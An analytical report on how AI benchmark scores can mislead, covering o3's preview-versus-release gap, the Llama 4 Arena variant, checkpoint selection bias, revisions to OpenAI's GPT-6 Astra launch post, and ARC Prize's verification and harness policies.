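OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The drop from the earlier model's 75.7% to 53% is too large to attribute to chance, because the standard error of the difference is only about 6.6 points. Missing answers don't account for it either. ARC Prize marked seven tasks wrong at medium effort because the model returned nothing, but getting all seven right would have raised the score only to 60%.

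At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because easier tasks tended to finish first. The full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, so it is unclear whether o3 at its highest setting would have matched the preview.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the difference. The released model accepted images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computation available for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but hadn't trained the released model on them directly. Those tasks are meant for training, so this wasn't cheating, but when ARC Prize published the preview's scores, it had not tested a version without that training. Because all of these things changed at once, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

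The same thing happened on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's December demonstration, when other models managed less than 2%. It also reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, published results for the released model on 18 April 2025, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025). *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10%”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the released model scored about 10%.

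Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production model for speed and practical use and made it cheaper to run. Candid.Technology, which quotes him, adds that Epoch AI used an updated version of FrontierMath, so the problems may have differed as well as the model. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower bound close to Epoch AI's result. The ARC-AGI comparison is therefore easier to interpret. But the FrontierMath result mattered more to customers, because two smaller OpenAI models, o3-mini-high and o4-mini, did better than the released o3, and someone who chose o3 for mathematics because of the 25% score would have picked the wrong model.

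ARC Prize, a third party, scored the preview on hidden tasks, which is better evidence than most launch tables contain. The scores were still poor evidence about the product, because independent testing on hidden tasks doesn't ensure that the lab will sell the model that was tested.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a similar problem in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model rated d points above another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 64% with a 100-point lead.

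A special version of Meta's Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on LMArena. Meta's announcement called this version experimental, but the model people could download was a different one. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta denied that it had artificially boosted the scores. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company had "fudged" the results (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). His former position gives his statement some weight as evidence of what Meta intended. The two rankings alone establish that second place didn't describe the public model.

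Arena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but the special Maverick still appeared on its leaderboard. In September, LMArena (2025) published a written policy of listing a model only if the public can download it, reach it through an API or use it in a widely accessible service.

A lab can also list a rival's model with a score from a different version of that model. In its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 30.4% on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. According to a footnote, the score comes from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. The footnote is accurate, but anyone who copies the score without the footnote will credit Fable with attacks that its safeguards might have blocked.

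### The best of many versions

Even if a lab releases the exact checkpoint it tested, the score may be too high because of how the lab chose that checkpoint. Near the end of development, a lab usually has several candidates that are good at slightly different things. The lab can reasonably test them all and release the best, but the winner's score probably includes some luck.

Suppose a lab has ten checkpoints that would all score 80% on average, and it measures each with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.54 standard errors too high, or 3.8 points (1.54 × 2.5). A lab that picks the checkpoint with the highest score would then announce about 84%, even though it measured every checkpoint honestly. A fresh run of the chosen checkpoint would give 80% on average.

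The 3.8 points are an upper estimate for a test like GPQA Diamond, because all ten checkpoints answer the same questions, so mainly the variation between runs matters. If that variation is 1.6 points, as in the earlier example of a model with 38 uncertain questions, the score of the best of the ten checkpoints would be about 2.4 points too high.

Selection can also find a better model. If the checkpoints' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same as the measurement error, the winner's score will be about 5.4 points above the group's average, with half of that gap due to real ability and half to luck.

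*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. LMArena let companies enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the results and publish only the score of the model they chose to release. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release. In the same period they found ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for image tasks.

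They also tried the practice by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the 17-point difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. With intervals of about 21 points on either side, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company exploits that noise when it enters many versions and keeps the best result.

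The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* claims in a summary that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

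Arena's figure is believable if all the versions are equally good. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about six points, and the top-scoring of 50 versions would be rated about 14 points too high. Arena also pointed out that the bias fades as new votes arrive. Half of it would be gone once the winner had collected as many new votes as old ones. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests, so luck alone can't lift a mediocre model to second place, though it can move a model several places where ratings are close together.

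For larger gains, a company needs versions that really differ in how much the site's voters like them. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That is fair if customers want what the voters want. But the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B were each slightly better on different benchmarks, so the winner on Chatbot Arena wasn't simply the better model.

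LMArena's first reply stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. This disappointed the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who thought it missed the main point. If companies can enter dozens of versions and hide all but the best result, they have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses useful information about the versions that did worse.

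Eight of the 13 researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena says that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, including vision models, and that this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI tested. That weakens the claim that Arena reserved private testing for a few favoured companies, but it doesn't affect the statistical argument.

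Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every result permanently and limit how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three. LMArena adopted neither proposal in its September 2025 policy. Companies can still test several versions, subject to the system's capacity, and receive the results privately. But LMArena now marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes. This reduces the effect of luck on the winning version's score, but doesn't reveal how many versions lost.

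### Changes to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon. It initially blamed a fault in its publishing software, then an internet outage. It later told Fortune that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

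Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that five metrics had changed. The last column below gives the figures from a later version. All scores are percentages.

| Metric | Model | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78, then 83 | 87.8 |
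| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

Three of the five changes, to the hallucination, mathematics and coding scores, made Astra look better. The largest of these was in mathematics, where Astra's score stayed at 97.6% but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from about 10 points to 20. The other two changes made Astra's competitors or its predecessor look better. This split is weak evidence of bias, although TNW thought the changes mostly favoured Astra. In the later version, the only remaining change in Astra's favour is 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench, while both Claude models' gains on HealthBench remain.

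OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. Different research teams produce the scores and send them to a central team for publication, which leaves room for mistakes. Random variation, which OpenAI also cited, is a poor explanation for the change in Fable 5.1's mathematics score. The percentages fit a test of 41 problems, on which the score would have fallen from 36 correct answers to 32. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and a copied score changes only if someone picks a different entry or the leaderboard changes. On the same test, the older Claude Fable 5 scores 90.2% in a Japanese version of OpenAI's post and 87.8% in the English version, so OpenAI seems to have had trouble keeping its tables consistent.

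OpenAI's explanations of the ExploitBench score are hard to reconcile. It told Fortune that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which would make 5.5% the right figure for the product. In the later post, OpenAI restored the 5.5% but called it an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using the maximum setting wouldn't face. By that account, 11.5% is closer to what they would get. Astra's 39.0% is far ahead of both figures, but it is about seven times the lower one and a little more than three times the higher one.

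Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who had criticised Astra's system card, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They said a company could do this very quickly and that it would help its marketing. The small rise on Terminal-Bench is consistent with benchmaxxing, but also with adding one more run to an average. The hallucination scores fit benchmaxxing less well, because both models' rates fell by two to three points and later returned to their original values together. That looks more like a change in the test's set-up than an attempt to find Astra's best score by rerunning the test.

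Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates. He told Fortune that the checkpoint, the computation allowed, the harness and the grading usually keep changing in the last days before a launch. This could easily explain changes made before publication. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received and 99.9% in the published post, which matches ARC Prize's own result with the more powerful of two harnesses. Chen's explanation works less well for figures that changed after publication and then changed back.

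Haste probably best explains most of the revisions, and OpenAI had made careless mistakes before. PC Gamer reported that a chart at the GPT-5 launch in 2025 had bars of equal height for o3's 69.1% and GPT-4o's 30.8% on a coding test. The mistake made GPT-5 look better by making o3 look much worse than it was, but nobody trying to deceive readers would have printed the correct numbers on the bars.

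Chen proposed that companies should state what changed in the assessment when they revise a benchmark score. The later version of OpenAI's post more or less does this for Sol's ExploitBench score, but it doesn't mention the other revisions. A reader who saw Fable 5.1 at 78% on launch day can't learn from the post why its score is now 87.8%.

### What a model card could reveal

Readers could detect a substituted version if the model card gave exact identifiers for the model behind each score and for the released model. They could then see that the December scores belonged to o3-preview, not o3. But the card wouldn't show whether the two models' scores differed by two points or 20. Outside evaluators had to run the released models to get o3's 53% and Maverick's 32nd place.

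An outside run can correct for selection among checkpoints because its random error is independent of the lab's. It is much less reliable for showing that selection took place. If a lab's score is 3.8 points too high on average and the outside score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the gap will be statistically significant only about one time in three. Even a significant gap might come from a difference in harnesses. Only the lab knows how many checkpoints and runs it tried, so it would have to report those numbers in the model card and explain how it chose among them. The lab could also remove most of the bias by choosing a checkpoint and then publishing the score from a new run, preferably on new questions.

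Neither a card nor an outside run would necessarily reveal that a company had revised a launch post. Forlini needed archived copies to find the changes, although a public change log like the one in Astra's system card would also have shown them. An outside run could help settle which of the three mathematics scores best describes Fable 5.1, but not whether Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2% or 2%, because OpenAI hasn't released that test.

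## How does ARC Prize verify a score?

ARC Prize, which measured the drop in score between o3's preview and its released version, is a nonprofit foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in April 2024. It builds the ARC-AGI benchmarks and tests leading models on tasks it keeps hidden. Its *Official Testing Policy* describes the procedure in enough detail for outsiders to compare it with the foundation's practice. The foundation mostly follows the policy, but a few exceptions affect how much a verified score means.

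### Puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds in the first version and 300 seconds in the second, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones.

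The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, it earns (h/a)² for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. ARC Prize caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the total. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first three gets at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

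ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human. It considers the lost score negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn only about 4%. But later levels are worth more, and a model that learned slowly and then played well would never reach them.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person doesn't complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

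### From hidden tasks to a published score

ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models and the private set, which only a few trusted partners can access, for its own competition. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, but ARC Prize reversed the balance in ARC-AGI-3 because it no longer wanted the public set to serve as training material.

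Before testing a model, ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the provider promises not to keep the tasks once the model has answered. It also keeps tools off by default. Web search is a particular concern because a model could reveal a hidden task by searching for help.

ARC Prize then uses its own open-source code to run the model. For each new model, it adds a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. Outsiders can run the same code only on the public tasks, so they can reproduce the method but not the verified score.

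ARC Prize runs a model once at each reasoning level on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that missing answers normally count as wrong. If technical failures make the results for a whole level unreliable, ARC Prize leaves that level out and explains why. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 has no ARC-AGI-2 score at maximum effort because its requests kept timing out.

ARC Prize must publish a score within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of the model's release if it tested the model before then. Sponsors can't extend the deadline. For its two older benchmarks, ARC Prize also publishes the model's answers, costs and times on the public tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it publishes replays that show every move of a game. Replays of hidden games would reveal their contents, so outsiders can presumably check only the public ones move by move.

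Researchers can submit their own systems too, and ARC Prize verifies a few of them. The code must be open source, run from a single notebook in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize compares the system's score on the public tasks with its score on the semi-private ones, since a large gap would suggest someone tuned the system to the public tasks. It accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

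The ARC-AGI-2 limit looks too tight for most scores. At a score of 60% on the 120 public tasks, the standard error is 4.5 points. If the tasks behaved like a random draw, a system with no unfair advantage on the public tasks would exceed a three-point limit at least half the time. Careful matching of the public and hidden sets should make this less frequent, and the problem is much smaller at a score of 95%. The ARC-AGI-3 limit is too loose for low scores. Any system that scores under 15% on the public games would pass even if it scored zero on the hidden ones.

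ARC Prize also contradicts itself about which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. In the policy, it says the public games are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. In the paper, it calls the public set "materially easier", and it said much the same in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread on X. The early scores support the paper. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. The sentence in the policy is probably a mistake. It doesn't change which submissions pass, because the limit applies in both directions, but it could mislead anyone who compares a company's public-set score with a verified one.

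An academic panel reviews the policy, the scoring and the security of the hidden tasks. The panel had four professors when ARC Prize announced it in November 2025, and the current policy names three. The panel doesn't check every result, so no outsider routinely re-examines a verified score. If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its hidden tasks or manipulated a result, its board decides how to respond, with advice from the panel. It can remove the score, announce the removal, and ban the offender, permanently if necessary.

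### Donors, servers and single runs

Five AI labs became donors in November 2025. ARC Prize said the money would pay for more and better games, the software behind them and work with researchers. It also accepts free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. It promises in the policy that donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab.

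Outsiders can check only some of these promises, such as publishing scores on time. ARC Prize also depends on the labs for early access to models. In OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt called GPT-6 Astra the best model his foundation had ever tested. An evaluator that appears in a company's announcement has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Still, the record doesn't suggest that ARC Prize hides unwelcome results. It published the released o3's much lower scores, and on the day OpenAI advertised 99.9% for Astra, it also published a score of 62.7%.

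The hidden tasks pass through the labs' servers, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab deletes them. ARC Prize admits that some may leak over time. Its main defences are the retention agreements and a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap could mean that models have learned the hidden tasks. This check stops working once models score close to 100% on both sets.

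A lab can prepare for the test without leaked tasks by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. The colour code is public, so this suggests that the model had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but not that it had seen hidden tasks. ARC Prize made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make such preparation less useful.

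ARC Prize chooses which models to test. For commercial models it requires more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that a company with many customers has less reason to build a model around one benchmark. Smaller developers can post their scores on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify those.

Small score differences are hard to interpret when each setting is run only once. Scores on individual games range from 0 to 100%, so a 62.7% average over 55 games has a standard error of at most 6.5 points. The random variation between two runs on the same games is smaller, but readers can't tell how much smaller from a single run. A model that leads another by three points in the middle of the scale may not be better.

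ARC Prize also changed its prompt after the first tests. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, as a hint to take notes. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with just an action, so they had no notes to carry over. In June 2026 ARC Prize changed the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but it didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The best of those models had scored 0.5% at launch. The old prompt may explain part of their failure, so comparisons with later models are not entirely fair.

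### A $10,000 limit and a $49,791 run

ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of each run on the semi-private set to $10,000. Yet ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs on that set that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, or about $358,500 in total.

Opus 4.8 had already gone slightly over the $10,000 limit in June, and ARC Prize responded that it would set a hard maximum for each game. An equal split among 55 games would allow about $182 per game, but Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 per game.

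ARC Prize gives no reason for the exception. It calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free credits, so it may have paid much less than the table shows. But the policy has no exemption for donated credits, and if there is one in practice, whether a model gets an expensive test could depend on whether its lab donates them. A spending limit can also affect the ranking, because a model that has to stop when its money runs out scores nothing on the levels it hasn't reached. ARC Prize could resolve the doubt by publishing which runs had a limit and whether any model hit it.

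### The refusal to test Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize kept to its rule on data retention even when that meant not running its verified tests on a new model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on terms that required the company to retain users' data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run the tests rather than expose its hidden tasks. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

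ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, the same two figures that OpenAI had in its Astra launch table. There is no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. The first Fable model with one is Fable 5.2, listed at 97.72% in an entry dated 9 November.

It isn't clear what changed. Anthropic may have agreed to delete the data from some tests, or ARC Prize may have decided that the older puzzles no longer needed as much protection. Those puzzles had already passed through many companies' servers, and the best models scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-3 games were newer and, until September, much better at separating strong models from weak ones.

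The refusal protected the games but left a gap in the ranking when Astra appeared. Willison pointed out that Fable 5 had no published result to compare with Astra's 99.9%. OpenAI's table has a dash for both Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, so Claude Opus 5 is the only Anthropic model it shows Astra beating on that benchmark.

### OpenAI's complaint about the harness

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said it would test models for official scores without a harness, meaning without special help with the games. Some software still had to pass the grid to the model and the model's move back to the game, and this software also controlled what the model could remember.

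ARC Prize had a good argument against giving models special help. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the harness seems to contain its designers' knowledge of particular kinds of game. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's own ability to learn.

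In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the minimal set-up was lowering its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and GPT-5.5 only 0.4%, although Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. After looking at Sol's attempts, OpenAI blamed two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written alongside them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 frames, while some levels take a person around 50 actions.

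OpenAI reran the public games through its newer programming interface, this time retaining the reasoning between turns and using compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear which of the two changes helped more.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just achieved. But Sol's score was OpenAI's own result on the public games, while Opus 5's was a verified result on the semi-private games, which seem to have been harder. In the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public score. At the same ratio, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games with the new settings, less than Opus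 5. That is only a rough guess, because the ratio might be different with those settings.

OpenAI's strongest point is that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A test that erases this reasoning measures a way of using the model that few customers would choose. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's case, because ARC Prize says it tries to give humans and machines the same test, but its human players could remember why they had made their last move.

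ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should be able to solve the games under plain conditions. The model can write down information it may need later, and choosing what to keep is part of the task. Using the same interface for every model also makes the results easy to compare, but it can still favor some models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the official harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

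Chollet accepted much of the complaint, but he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He was willing to allow general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Different companies would then have different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

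His rule is sensible but will be hard to enforce. Compaction is useful outside ARC-AGI-3, since programmers rely on it in long coding sessions. But a lab could tune the details of a general feature like this until its model scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the tuning.

### Two scores for Astra

By September ARC Prize had two official set-ups. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model can use its developer's own features for managing memory, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

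| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

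The harness made far more difference than the reasoning effort. TNW noticed that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens and were almost four times as fast.

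The six Provider Adapter scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, which gives some reassurance about the lack of repeated runs. The 99.9% may reflect a little luck, since it is the best of the six.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this odd result. With private reasoning turned off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. The low-effort run would then have lost thinking that the run without reasoning kept. This would fit both OpenAI's complaint and the high cost of the run without reasoning, but it is a guess, because each setting was run only once.

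OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one, so the comparison between them was invalid. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in the table, but by only 55 when both use the Standard harness. The other 37 points come from moving Astra to the Provider Adapter harness. Sol has no verified score in that harness, so the gap with both models using it is unknown.

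OpenAI disclosed part of this in a footnote, where it said that it had run Astra with two changed settings and that the changes didn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. It should have also said that the other models in the row were tested without those settings, because five weeks earlier it had reported that the same two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. OpenAI couldn't rerun Sol on the hidden games without ARC Prize's help, but it could have printed the 62.7% next to the 7.8%. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the false comparison without mentioning the harness.

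The claim that Astra matched human efficiency also comes from the Provider Adapter harness. Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions there than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Neither ARC Prize nor Knoop took this as proof of artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

A developer choosing a model will usually learn more from the Provider Adapter score, but only the Standard harness tests Sol and Astra the same way. The improvement on that harness is still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

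In April, ARC Prize said official scores would use no harness, but by September it had adopted one that suited OpenAI. The change seems justified, although ARC Prize could be accused of making it to please a large lab. The criticism of the old test was public and specific, and ARC Prize kept that test and published both sets of scores and costs. It had also predicted in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up behind the labs' programming interfaces, which is where retained reasoning and compaction are.

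### Claude Opus 5 in outside harnesses

Opus 5's verified 30.16% is a July score on the semi-private set, from before ARC Prize began reporting results for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had little time, so it tested the model only at high effort. The model might have scored higher at maximum effort.

Other companies soon reported much higher scores for the same model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, says in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 completed every level with the Strands harness. It also mentions a score of 100% with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents presents the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% as ability that the model doesn't use without a harness.

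Its run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, so the two scores come from different tasks. Nvidia's run almost certainly used the public games too, because outsiders can't run the hidden ones. The harness probably helped a great deal, since Opus 5 left many of the public games unfinished in ARC Prize's own test. But comparing a public score with a semi-private one can't show how much it helped.

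Besides giving Opus 5 a better memory, the Strands harness let it search a log of the whole game and write and run programs. It wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The harness drew on PRO-LONG, a research harness whose makers had helped ARC Prize test ARC-AGI-3 before its release, although Strands Agents describes it as the same minimal harness that developers use every day. It would be hard to show that such a harness contains no knowledge of the benchmark, as Chollet's rule requires. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, and said that those results reflected the model and its tools together.

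Public scores can be even less informative than this. The software company Agno reported several perfect scores on the public games, but disclosed in *ARC-AGI Arcade* that its agents had reused lessons from earlier attempts. Human testers got only one attempt at each game. One of Agno's runs, with a Gemini model, started with knowledge that GPT-5.6 had gathered. ARC Prize built a harness with as much human knowledge of the games as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public set. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that ARC Prize adapted to play the games, scored 5.2%.

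### Verified results since Astra

Several models from other companies have now caught up with Astra. The table shows a selection of the newer ARC-AGI-3 scores that ARC Prize lists, with the date of each entry:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
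| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 5.81% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize promised in its policy to label the harness behind each ARC-AGI-3 result, but this list has no such labels. GPT-6's score is 99.95%, so it must come from the Provider Adapter harness, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column comes from the Standard one. Readers who compare the two will repeat the mistake in OpenAI's launch table. They also can't tell whether Grok 4.7 scored 10% because it is much weaker than Sonnet 5.5 or because it had a plainer harness. The explanatory text on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both harnesses but doesn't identify which one produced each score.

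The entries can also be vague about the model. ARC Prize gives one score for GPT-6.2 and doesn't specify whether Astra or Sol reached 100%.

The scores no longer distinguish the top models. Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 1.4 points, which is less than the 1.8 points that one of the 55 games is worth.

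## Who else checks the labs, and how independent are they?

ARC Prize tests models only on its own puzzles and games, so outside evidence about coding, science or dangerous abilities has to come from other organisations. An evaluator can be independent of the labs in some respects but not others, so it matters who chooses the test, who runs it, who pays, who grants access to the model, and who decides what to publish.

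The table compares six evaluators on these five questions. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A third is an academic project, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on existing benchmarks.

| Evaluator | Chooses the test | Runs it | Pays | Grants access | Decides what to publish |
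|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Donors and clients; OpenAI funded FrontierMath | Nobody, for public models | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Its customers | Nobody, for public models; the developer, before launch | Artificial Analysis |
| METR | METR, within an agreed scope when it works inside a lab | METR | Donors; labs supply access and tokens | The lab, except for public models | Depends on the agreement |
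| AISI | AISI | AISI | British government | Developers, by voluntary agreement | AISI; developers choose what enters their system cards |
| CAISI | CAISI | CAISI | US government | Developers, by voluntary agreement; nobody, for open weights | CAISI; developers choose what enters their system cards |
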